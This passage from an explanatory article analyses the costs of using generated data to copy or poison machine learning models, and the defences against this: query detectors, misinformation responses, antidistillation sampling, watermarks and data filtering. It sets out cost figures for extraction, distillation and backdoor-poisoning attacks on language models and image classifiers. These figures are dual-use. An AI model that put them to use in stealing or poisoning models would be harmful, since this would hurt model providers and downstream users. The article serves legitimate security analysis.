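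The cost of manual work has also become harder to interpret, because some crowd workers use language models. Veniamin Veselovsky and co-authors estimated in 2023 that 33% to 46% of crowd workers on a summarising task had done so. Someone who pays $0.09 for a human label may therefore receive one that a model generated.

Later results are mixed. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) describes a follow-up on five text classification tasks, in which open models also beat crowd workers and came close to ChatGPT. Members of the same research group worked on the follow-up, so it is not fully independent. In another study in the survey, GPT-3.5 beat crowd workers on one task but only matched them on two, even though it first wrote explanations for its worked examples.

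Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues (2023) were more sceptical in *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* They found that the accuracy of ChatGPT and open models varied widely on simple yes/no questions about tweets from US news media. A small classifier trained on hand-labelled examples generally did better than either.

For an attacker, the most useful result may be one from 2024 by Michael Heseltine and Bernhard Clemm von Hohenberg. They trained some classifiers on political texts labelled by GPT-4 and others on texts labelled by experts, and got almost identical results. For labels of this kind, $E$ appears to be close to 1. The texts were real, so the result applies to synthetic labels and not to synthetic inputs.

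### The price of machine work

Language model providers charge by the token, and output tokens cost several times as much as input tokens. In August 2025, OpenAI charged $0.40 per million output tokens for GPT-5 nano, its cheapest model at the time, and $10 for GPT-5. Anthropic charged $25 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Providers also bill for hidden reasoning, which can multiply the cost of a short answer. Some halve the price for customers who can wait several hours.

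At OpenAI's March 2023 price, the $0.003 per label in Gilardi and colleagues' study paid for 1,500 tokens. With GPT-5 nano, 1,500 input tokens cost $0.000075. A machine label using that many tokens could therefore cost about 1/1,200 of the crowd worker's price instead of 1/30, if the model answers in a word or two without reasoning first.

Queries to image classifiers have not become cheaper the way data generation has. *Knockoff Nets* (2018) gives a typical price of $1 to $2 per 1,000 images. In 2025, Google's Cloud Vision service charged $1.50 per 1,000, falling to $1 after the first 5 million in a month. As generation gets cheaper, the fee for querying the target becomes a larger part of the cost of an attack.

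| Item | Approximate price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd label for a picture, ten classes | $0.0075 | 2019 |
| Crowd label for a tweet or news article | $0.09 | 2023 |
| Question and answer written by a crowd worker | $0.13 | 2016 |
| Expert label in a legal contract | $150 | 2021 |
| 500-token article, GPT-5 nano | $0.0002 | 2025 |
| 500-token article, GPT-5 | $0.005 | 2025 |
| 500-token article, Claude Opus 4.6 | $0.0125 | 2026 |
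| Generated picture, Google's Imagen 4 Fast | $0.02 | 2025 |
| Query to an image classifier, Google Cloud Vision | $0.0015 | 2025 |

### Prices that researchers reported for attacks

Papers on attacks often quote a low price. *Knockoff Nets* describes using $30 of queries to copy a commercial service that detects facial characteristics. At the prices the paper quotes, $30 would pay for queries on 15,000 to 30,000 pictures. The copy was 76% to 82% as accurate as the service.

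Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street!*, estimated that copying BERT-based models cost between $5.42 and $516.05 in queries. Google did not sell most of the services they copied, so they used its prices for two similar services. The $62.35 estimate for a film review classifier matches a rate of $1 per 1,000 queries after 5,000 free ones. They also estimated that a million short translations would cost $2,000 and that transcribing 300 hours of telephone calls would cost $430.56. They caution that free allowances and free public versions of a service could lower the real cost.

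*Model Leeching* (2023), by Lewis Birch and co-authors, reports spending $50 to copy ChatGPT's ability to answer SQuAD questions. The Stanford team behind Alpaca spent less than $500 generating its 52,000 examples, under a cent each, and less than $100 on training. Alber and co-authors generated 2,000 false vaccine articles for $5.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and co-authors estimated the cost of a different part of a poisoning attack, getting the attacker's images into a dataset. Some large image datasets are lists of web addresses, and some of the domains in them have expired. Anyone who buys such a domain can choose which images later users of the dataset download from it. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images, or of a similar list called COYO-700M.

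| Attack | Reported cost | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *Knockoff Nets*, face analysis | $30 | Collecting and cropping face pictures, training, and checking the test images by hand |
| Krishna and colleagues, BERT models | $5.42 to $516.05 | Training, and finding out which kinds of query work |
| *Model Leeching*, question answering | $50 | The questions, which crowd workers had already written |
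| Alpaca, instruction following | Less than $600 | The 175 human-written seed tasks, the staff's time and the development of LLaMA |
| Alber and co-authors, medical poison | $5 | Getting the articles into a training set and past its filters |
| Carlini and co-authors, expired domains | $60 | Making the poisoned pictures |

Most of these figures cover only one step. An engineer who costs $50 an hour and spends a week on the attack adds $2,000, more than 60 times the query bill in *Knockoff Nets*. The $50 figure in *Model Leeching* leaves out even more. It would have been less than half a percent of the total if Birch and co-authors had paid for the SQuAD questions at the original rate.

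The expired domains cost about $60 for LAION's 40,000 affected pictures, or $0.0015 per picture. Replacing all of them with new pictures from Imagen 4 Fast would cost $800, so generation would cost more than the domains unless the attacker reused a few pictures.

The medical articles cost $0.0025 each to generate. A person earning $15 an hour and writing one every 20 minutes would cost $5 per article, 2,000 times as much. The 296,000 articles needed to poison the same share of a 14.8-trillion-token training set would cost $740 to generate and about $1.5 million to write by hand.

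Large distillation campaigns would be expensive even with automation. If the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic alleged in February 2026 averaged 1,000 output tokens each, they would have cost about $240,000 at the list price of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-priced model. That is 1.5 cents per answer, far less than a person would charge to write the same amount.

Gilardi and colleagues bought both human and machine labels for the same texts, but none of the researchers on these attack projects bought a hand-made dataset to compare with their own. A fair test would train one surrogate on each kind of data against the same target, continue until both surrogates reached the same score, and count all the hours people spent on each.

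### How much cheap queries are worth

Krishna and colleagues trained their target models on different fractions of the real data as well as on all of it. This allows an indirect comparison, because we can estimate how many real examples would have produced the same score as the attacker's queries. In the table, these queries are sentences or paragraphs from Wikipedia, altered to fit each task. The last two columns are approximate, interpolated from the published scores.

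| Task | Queries | Query cost | Copy's score | Real examples for the same score | Cost per real example matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 67,349 | $62 | 91.4% | 10,100 | $0.006 |
| Questions about a text (SQuAD) | 87,599 | $115 | 86.1 | 15,300 | $0.008 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 392,702 | $388 | 77.8% | Fewer than 39,270 | More than $0.01 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 3.9 million | About $3,900 | 79.3% | Fewer than 39,270 | More than $0.10 |
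| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 9,427 | $5 | 66.8% | 2,800 | $0.002 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 471,350 | $516 | 72.7% | 6,400 | $0.08 |

For SQuAD, a query cost about a hundredth as much as a crowd worker's question. But each query was worth only about a sixth as much as a real question, so the attacker's cost advantage was about 17 to 1, which is still enough to absorb large fixed costs.

The cost advantage of automated generation shrinks as the attack grows. On BoolQ, the first 9,427 queries cost $0.002 per real example matched. Spending another $511 on a larger attack matched only about 3,700 more, at $0.14 each, slightly more than the cost of a SQuAD question. On MNLI, 3.9 million queries produced a worse model than 39,270 real examples did. Assuming no volume discount on queries, an attacker who could buy real sentence pairs for less than $0.10 each would have done better to buy them.

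An attacker can save more money by choosing better inputs than by finding cheaper queries. The SQuAD attack needed ten times as many queries to reach nearly the same score with random words as with Wikipedia text, and those queries cost about $1,150. Wikipedia text is free, so an attacker who can use it has no reason to generate random words.

### A few thousand generated pictures

Ye and colleagues used 2,500 generated pictures and 60,000 noisy copies to replicate a CIFAR-10 classifier. Generating the pictures took ten hours. Google rented out the kind of chip they used for $1.20 an hour, so this step cost $12 if one chip did the work. At the speeds they report, making and filtering all the noisy copies would take another four hours and cost about $5. Querying the target classifier 62,500 times at Google's classification price would cost $94.

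The total cost is about $111, or $0.0018 per example. Ye and colleagues do not say how many examples they discarded. If 80% were kept, the attacker would have paid about $140 for about 78,000 examples.

Labelling the 50,000 pictures in CIFAR-10's training set by hand would cost $375 at the crowd workers' rate, plus the cost of finding the pictures. The synthetic method is therefore cheaper, though it gives a slightly less accurate copy. A day of an engineer's time would cost more than either set of labels, so at this scale an attacker would probably choose whichever method is easier to set up, although reconnaissance would still require the target's labels.

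A low price does not guarantee a usable copy. Zhuang and colleagues used 5,000 pictures generated from class names to make a copy that was 27.4% accurate. At the prices in the table, generating that many pictures with Imagen 4 Fast and running the queries to label them would cost about $108. The queries for their much better copy, which used real pictures, would cost $7.50.

### Millions of queries

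Most of the cost of data-free extraction comes from queries, since the attacker's own small network generates the images for comparatively little. Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries to copy a CIFAR-10 classifier. Sent in a single month, these would cost $22,500 at Google's prices, with $7,500 for the first 5 million and $15,000 for the rest. The 2 million queries for SVHN would cost $3,000.

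Later hard-label methods need fewer queries but are still expensive. CaBaGE's 8 million queries on CIFAR-10 would cost $10,500, and MetaDFME's 10 million would cost $12,500.

Collecting real data could well be cheaper. If someone earning $15 an hour can find and save two suitable pictures a minute, gathering 50,000 would take 417 hours and cost $6,250. Paying three crowd workers to label each picture would add $1,125. The total of $7,375 is about a third of the price of the 20 million queries, and the attacker would keep the dataset. The two methods would cost the same if the target charged about $0.37 per 1,000 queries.

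The attacker may not need the human labels. Jagielski and colleagues made their copy with 250 queries and 50,000 unlabelled pictures, and Google's free monthly allowance of 1,000 queries would cover those 250. Their copy was about as accurate as the data-free one, so on these figures the data-free attack would be cheaper only if each unlabelled picture cost more than $0.45.

Pictures that somebody else has already collected are cheaper still. The attack in *Knockoff Nets* used 60,000 photographs from ImageNet, which would cost $90 to query at the 2025 price, and produced a classifier of everyday objects with 0.96 times the target's accuracy. The ratio was 0.89 for birds and indoor scenes, and 0.82 for eye scans, which do not appear in ImageNet. In one test, a bird classifier reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000 when the attack chose pictures based on the target's earlier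 answers, though the attacker's collection included the target's own training pictures.

An attacker who pays for a data-free attack may also get a less accurate copy of the model than the original experiment suggests. A commercial service that accepts only image files would force the attacker to round the pixel values, and rounding made the copy less accurate in tests by Zhuang and colleagues.

The data-free attack would still be cheaper in some circumstances. Truong and colleagues point out that a high number of queries is not a problem if the target runs offline on a device the attacker has. The attacker then pays only for computing. They also argue that a good substitute dataset for a valuable model may cost nearly as much as training a model from scratch. If 50,000 specialist pictures cost $5 each, collecting them would cost $250,000, and 20 million queries would be much cheaper, assuming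 the attack works on such pictures.

### Where manual work is still worth paying for

In specialist subjects, such as the tumour images that Zhuang and colleagues tested, a generator may produce data with an effective-sample ratio close to zero, which would make the data poor value at any price. Expert labels are the most expensive item in the price table, but an attacker who copies a model gets the labels from the target. They have to buy realistic inputs, and a hospital's old images could be worth far more to them than a better generator. For poisoning, the attacker may also need an expert to write examples that other experts would accept.

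For very small datasets, set-up costs matter more than the price per example. Jun Yan and co-authors used 52 poisoned examples to change a chatbot's answers about a politician. Writing one every five minutes at $15 an hour would take less than four and a half hours and cost $65. A language model would write them for a few cents, but writing them by hand would be cheaper if an engineer earning $50 an hour needed more than about 80 minutes to prepare and check the model's output. The gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used are an exception, since a very short program can make 250 of them.

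Saving money on inputs matters little when the attacker can send only a limited number of queries. With 5,000 queries each on satellite pictures, real images gave a far more accurate copy than Stealix did. Those queries would cost $7.50 at Google's price, but if the provider allows no more, the attacker cannot buy extra ones to make up for poor pictures. Paying even $1 for each real picture could then be sensible. Limits on accounts and requests therefore make good data more valuable and attacks more expensive.

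If a person has to confirm every automatic label, the attacker still pays for human labelling, which can use up the savings. Heseltine and Clemm von Hohenberg tested a compromise in which GPT-4 labelled each text several times and an expert decided only the cases where the answers differed, which raised accuracy. With the figures of Gilardi and colleagues, two runs would cost $0.006 per text, and having a crowd worker label the 9% on which they disagreed would add an average of $0.008 per text. The total, $0.014, is less than a sixth of the price of labelling everything by hand. Comparing runs catches only mistakes that vary between them, so someone still has to label a random sample to find the mistakes the model makes every time.

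## How defenders detect synthetic attack data or reduce its value

Defenders can protect a target model from copying when queries arrive or when the model answers them, and they can protect a training set from poisoning when someone trains a model on collected data.

### Looking for unusual queries

The best-known early detector is PRADA, which Mika Juuti and co-authors published in 2018. For each new query from a customer, it measures the distance to that customer's nearest earlier query that the target model put in the same class. Ordinary pictures vary, so these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and PRADA raises an alarm when they no longer do.

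Jacobian-based augmentation is easy to catch this way. Each new digit differs from its parent by 0.1 in every one of 784 pixels, so the distance between them is $\sqrt{784\times0.1^2}=2.8$, or slightly less if some pixels reach the edge of the valid range. Distances between real handwritten digits would not cluster at 2.8. In the researchers' tests, PRADA detected every extraction attack published up to then and raised no false alarms.

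Random noise is easier to catch by comparing each query with the target's training data. Gurve, Behera and colleagues (2024), in *MisGUIDE*, built a detector of this kind. A neural network turns each picture into a list of 1,024 features. The defender calculates the average $\mu_c$ and the covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the features for each class, then measures how far a query $x$ lies from the nearest class:

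$$D(x)=\min_c\,(x-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(x-\mu_c)$$

This formula, the squared Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much each class normally varies. If frogs vary a lot in colour but little in shape, an odd shape adds more to the distance than an odd colour. Noise lies far from every class, and so do most pictures from a generator trained without photographs.

Pictures from Stable Diffusion are harder to detect because they look like real subjects, and separately generated pictures are not a fixed distance apart. The MisGUIDE detector separated CIFAR-10 photographs from CIFAR-100 ones with an AUC of 98.03%, so it can recognise realistic pictures of the wrong subjects. But Gurve and colleagues report no test on generated pictures of the right subjects, which an attacker can make from class names alone. A stricter threshold would catch more of these pictures, but it would also flag more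 honest customers who submit unusual ones.

Spreading queries over many accounts weakens any detector that examines one account at a time. If 100 accounts shared the 6,400 queries that Papernot and colleagues sent to MetaMind, each would send only 64, too few to reveal much about the shape of a curve. The campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026 averaged about 670 exchanges per account, which would not be unusual for a busy programmer. Providers therefore try to link accounts. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* explains that a single request may look normal, while repetition, similar wording, payment methods and timing reveal a campaign.

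### Rounding and hard labels

A provider can also return less information by rounding the probabilities, as Florian Tramèr and co-authors suggested in 2016. Most customers would never notice the missing digits, but DFME depends on changes as small as the one from 0.700 to 0.701, and both values become 0.70 when the provider rounds to two decimal places. Rounding also turns very small probabilities into zero, which has no logarithm, so the attacker cannot recover their logits exactly.

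Attackers responded by training the generator against the surrogate, as DisGUIDE and similar methods do. Even hard labels, the most extreme form of rounding, weaken these attacks without stopping them. In tests by Gurve and colleagues, DisGUIDE's copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 94.2% accuracy with confidence vectors and 87.5% with hard labels. The drop in accuracy is larger when there are more classes, as in CaBaGE's tests on CIFAR-100.

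Hard labels are less useful to honest customers than rounded confidence scores. If the interface returns only "healthy" or "tumour", for example, a hospital cannot pick out the scans the classifier is less than 90% sure about for a doctor to review.

### Giving suspicious queries wrong answers

MisGUIDE combines the detector above with deliberate errors. If a query looks like part of the training distribution, the system returns the target's true answer. If it doesn't, the system returns a random answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. Gurve and colleagues chose $p=0.7$ as the best compromise.

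The table shows the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Adaptive Misinformation, an earlier defence by Sanjay Kariyappa and Moinuddin Qureshi, also alters the answers to unusual queries, but without the random choice.

| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy made with DFME, confidence vectors | 88.4% | 14.0% | 22.5% |
| Copy made with DisGUIDE, confidence vectors | 94.2% | 13.4% | 24.3% |
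| Copy made with DisGUIDE, hard labels | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy for honest users | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Adaptive Misinformation gave slightly better protection, but it lowered accuracy for honest users by 18.3 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for MisGUIDE. The 3.7-point drop allows a rough estimate of how often MisGUIDE mistakes an honest user for an attacker. A random answer is right one time in ten, so giving random answers for a group of pictures lowers accuracy on them by about 85 points. Since 70% of flagged pictures got a random answer, the detector must have flagged about 6% of honest queries, or more if those pictures were hard to classify anyway. It would probably flag more of real customers' pictures, which would vary more than the test pictures, since those came from the same collection as the training pictures.

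Every query also has to pass through the detector, a large network that is 98.10% accurate on CIFAR-10. The model it protects is less accurate, at 95.54%, so a provider might reasonably consider selling access to the detector instead.

DFME and DisGUIDE used their published settings except for batch size, so neither had adapted to MisGUIDE. Gurve and colleagues also report four attacks that used Knockoff Nets queries, including one that tries to infer the true answers from altered ones. The copies reached 13.63% to 17.48% accuracy against MisGUIDE, compared with 71.23% to 85.63% against ModelGuard, a competing defence. These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret, because the paper's conclusion still lists a comparison with ModelGuard as future work.

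### Reasoning that teaches badly

*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) changes which of several acceptable words a language model writes, so that its reasoning still leads to the right answer but is poor material for training another model. Random answers would also be poor training material, but they would be useless to paying users.

The provider needs a proxy student, a smaller model that stands in for the attacker's. Let $\theta$ be its weights and $g$ the direction in which they would have to move to make it worse at a set of test problems. For each possible next token $v$, the provider compares the proxy with a slightly damaged copy:

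$$\Delta(v)\approx\frac{\log P_{\theta+\epsilon g}(v)-\log P_{\theta}(v)}{\epsilon}$$

If the damaged copy gives a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token should push a student towards the damage. The provider then samples the next token from

$$P(v)\;\propto\;P_T(v)^{1/\tau}\,e^{\lambda\Delta(v)},$$

where $P_T$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 60% of the time and "then" 40%, with $\tau=1$. If the last factor is 1 for "so" and 2 for "then", the weights become 0.6 and 0.8, and the model writes "then" 57% of the time. A reader loses nothing, but thousands of such choices add up in the student.

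In a talk also called *Antidistillation Sampling*, Zico Kolter, one of the method's developers, described a setting at which the teacher solved about 80% of the problems. The student's accuracy fell from 62% with ordinary sampling to about 45%. The teacher's accuracy was held equal in this comparison, but a provider with nothing to protect could choose a more accurate setting. The provider also has to run the proxy and its damaged copy for every token. Some of the text was also strange, with fragments of computer code appearing in otherwise sensible reasoning about schoolchildren's money.

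Kolter expected that a determined attacker could get around the method. Reinforcement learning could also help the student model catch up, as it did in the tests by Javaheri and colleagues.

### Watermarks that survive training

A watermark does nothing to make the copy worse. It gives the provider evidence that someone trained on its model's output. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and co-authors published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" part, and the model slightly favours green tokens. If the two parts are equal, ordinary text is about half green. For a text with $T$ tokens, $G$ of them green, the score is

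$$z=\frac{G-T/2}{\sqrt T/2}.$$

With 130 green tokens out of 200, $z$ is 4.24, which would happen by chance about once in 90,000 texts.

A student trained on marked text picks up a weaker form of the same preference. Tom Sander and co-authors called this "radioactivity" in 2024. With access to the student's weights, they could detect it with high confidence when only 5% of the fine-tuning text was watermarked. Even a faint signal can be detected with enough text. A student that writes green tokens 51% of the time reaches the same score of 4.24 after about 45,000 tokens, assuming the tokens are independent.

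Watermarking seems to affect honest users little. Google DeepMind tested its text watermark on nearly 20 million Gemini answers, and users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally. However, an attacker who expects the watermark may be able to remove it. In 2025, Leyi Pan and co-authors tested several ways of removing an inherited watermark and found two that eliminated it, one of them without reducing what the student learned. LoRD's surrogate is also less likely to inherit the watermark. A watermark can therefore identify a careless copier, but a model without one may still have been trained on copied answers.

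### What the providers reported in 2026

Language model providers now combine several of these measures and focus them on hidden reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) cites "early evidence" that new methods have reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers specifically to reasoning tokens. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company as saying that the number extracted is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before".

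The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes a three-part system. Anthropic restricts the movement of reasoning data between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block extraction attempts, and penalises persistent abusers with bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. For example, only the organisation that made a request to Claude Sonnet 5.5 can use the resulting reasoning, according to KultureGeek. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after a campaign began.

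Anthropic says the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, but a service with 10 million legitimate requests a day could still block up to 10,000 of them. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September, customers may have to pay for a blocked request even when they receive no answer, and that several developers had to change their software to fit the new restrictions. Anthropic also says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic.

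On 20 November, OpenAI published results from tests of whether automated attackers could recover reasoning that a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning produced during the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, Asianet Newsable reports. The attacks came from six attacker models and adapted to the system's responses, according to OKDIARIO.

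*s1* used 1,000 traces. If each success yielded one complete trace, an attacker who wanted that many would have needed about 1,850 attempts before and would need 500,000 now. That many attempts would be hard to hide from a company that already acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

But both companies measured their own defences, and nobody outside has audited the results. Anthropic's total excludes any extraction it did not recognise. The figure also depends on how hard the distillers were trying at the time and, as KultureGeek notes, does not show whether they have moved to other providers. Anthropic doesn't know how long the protections will keep working. OpenAI's test avoids some of these problems because the company controlled the attacks. But the test compared two different models, so the new safeguards may not account for the whole improvement.

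The 0.2% figure is more credible because it comes from adaptive testing rather than a fixed list of old attacks, but other defences with similar figures have later failed. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and co-authors examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

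Neither company's figure covers distillation from ordinary answers, which customers still receive and can train on. The Frontier Model Forum points out that adversarial distillers often have only the teacher's outputs. In OpenAI's teacher-student study, the student that saw only visible outputs still improved a great deal with reinforcement learning. A 99% fall in stolen reasoning could therefore reduce what the attacker's model learns by much less than 99%. How much less probably depends on the subject, since a finished program reveals more about how to produce it than the answer to a mathematics problem does.

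Bans and account limits do restrict ordinary answers as well, but neither company has published how many of those distillers still collect.

### Checking data before training

Defenders have to counter poisoned data without knowing who the attacker is, and often without knowing what the poison is for. The simplest defence is to keep a record of each example's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether it has changed. When Nicholas Carlini and co-authors showed how cheaply someone could buy expired domains listed in image datasets, they suggested distributing a cryptographic hash with each web address. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. A developer who downloads a replaced picture would see that its hash does not match the original. However, the hashes also fail to match when a website merely resizes the picture, so strict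 checking throws away good data.

Provenance checks cannot help if the data were poisoned before anyone recorded the hash. They also can't show whether to trust a dataset of known origin, such as the answers of a well-known public model that somebody had given biased instructions.

Deduplication removes repeated text. Developers usually break each document into short word sequences and discard one of two documents that share most of them. They may also delete long passages that occur in several places. Katherine Lee and co-authors set the minimum length for such passages at 50 tokens in 2021. Deduplication works well against mass copying like that of the Pravda network, but a one-sentence payload, as in the Virus Infection Attack, would be too short for the 50-token minimum. Attackers can also avoid repetition by using a language model to write the same false claim in thousands of different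 ways.

Outlier filters flag examples that lie far from the rest. They work against crude poison, such as a picture of a 7 labelled as a 1 or a document that ends in random tokens. Attackers who know about the filter can generate examples that stay within its limits, as pGAN is designed to do. In 2018, Pang Wei Koh and co-authors added 3% poisoned data to a spam filter's training set and raised its error rate from 3% to 24%, even though the defender removed outliers.

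The reviews in LLMBkd show why fluent clean-label poison is so difficult to detect. Each one could come from an ordinary reviewer with a slightly odd style. The link between style and label appears only across the whole set, so a filter that judges examples one at a time cannot detect it. The number lists in subliminal learning are an extreme case because they contain no words.

A detector of machine-written text might still catch the reviews. Most such detectors work because language models tend to produce words that other language models rate as probable. Binoculars, which Abhimanyu Hans and co-authors introduced in 2024, detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human ones, but no attacker was trying to avoid detection. In 2025, Yize Cheng and co-authors tested a range of detectors on text rewritten to pass as human, and the share caught at a 1% false-positive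 rate fell by an average of 87.88%.

Even with a perfect detector, many developers couldn't discard all synthetic data, because they buy or generate some of it on purpose and a good deal of harmless web text is now machine-written. Phantom Transfer showed in 2026 that filters can fail even when the defender knows how the attack works. Checking what a text claims, as Alber and co-authors did with medical relationships, or comparing whole datasets seems more promising, but both require some idea of what to look for.

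### What a defence does to the attacker's costs

A defence that doesn't stop an attack may still make it too expensive. In the earlier film review example, after fixed costs of $2,000, the attacker could match a $0.10 hand-made review for $0.01. The table shows how the attacker's costs change with the yield and the number of labelled reviews the surrogate needs.

| Effect of the defence | Cost of matching one hand-made review | Hand-made reviews at which automation becomes cheaper |
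|---|---|---|
| None | $0.01 | 22,200 |
| Half the yield | $0.02 | 25,000 |
| Twice as many queries for the same score | $0.02 | 25,000 |
| Both | $0.04 | 33,300 |

Either change doubles the attacker's variable cost, but automation remains much cheaper than writing reviews by hand. The defender has to raise the cost of a synthetic review tenfold to match that of a handwritten one. Small improvements in detection therefore matter less than they appear to, unless the attacker was already close to giving up.

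Defences at the query stage mainly hurt attackers who have no real data. Truong and colleagues, who had none, used 20 million queries, and doubling that number at Google's prices would raise the bill from $22,500 to $42,500. Jagielski and colleagues had real pictures and used 250 queries. Doubling that number would cost nothing, because 500 queries are still within the free monthly allowance. A cap on queries works better than a higher price against an attacker who has money but can't open enough accounts.

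Charging for blocked requests changes the calculation for distillation. If an extracted answer costs $q$, a blocked attempt costs $b$ and a share $y$ of attempts succeeds, the price of each success is

$$q+b\,\frac{1-y}{y}.$$

Suppose an answer costs 1.5 cents and only 1% of attempts succeed. If blocked attempts are free, the attacker pays 1.5 cents per success and loses only time. If each blocked attempt costs a tenth of a cent, a success costs 11.4 cents, more than seven times as much. Honest customers also pay a tenth of a cent whenever the classifier blocks their request by mistake.

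Filtering adds little to the cost of a poisoning attack. If 1% of pages survive a developer's filters, an attacker would need to generate 25,000 pages to plant a backdoor, which would cost $5 at GPT-5 nano's price for short articles. Halving the survival rate would raise the cost to $10. For generation to cost even $5,000, the filters would have to let through only one page in 100,000, and the attacker would have to publish 25 million pages. Long before that point, publishing the pages unnoticed would be harder than paying to generate them.
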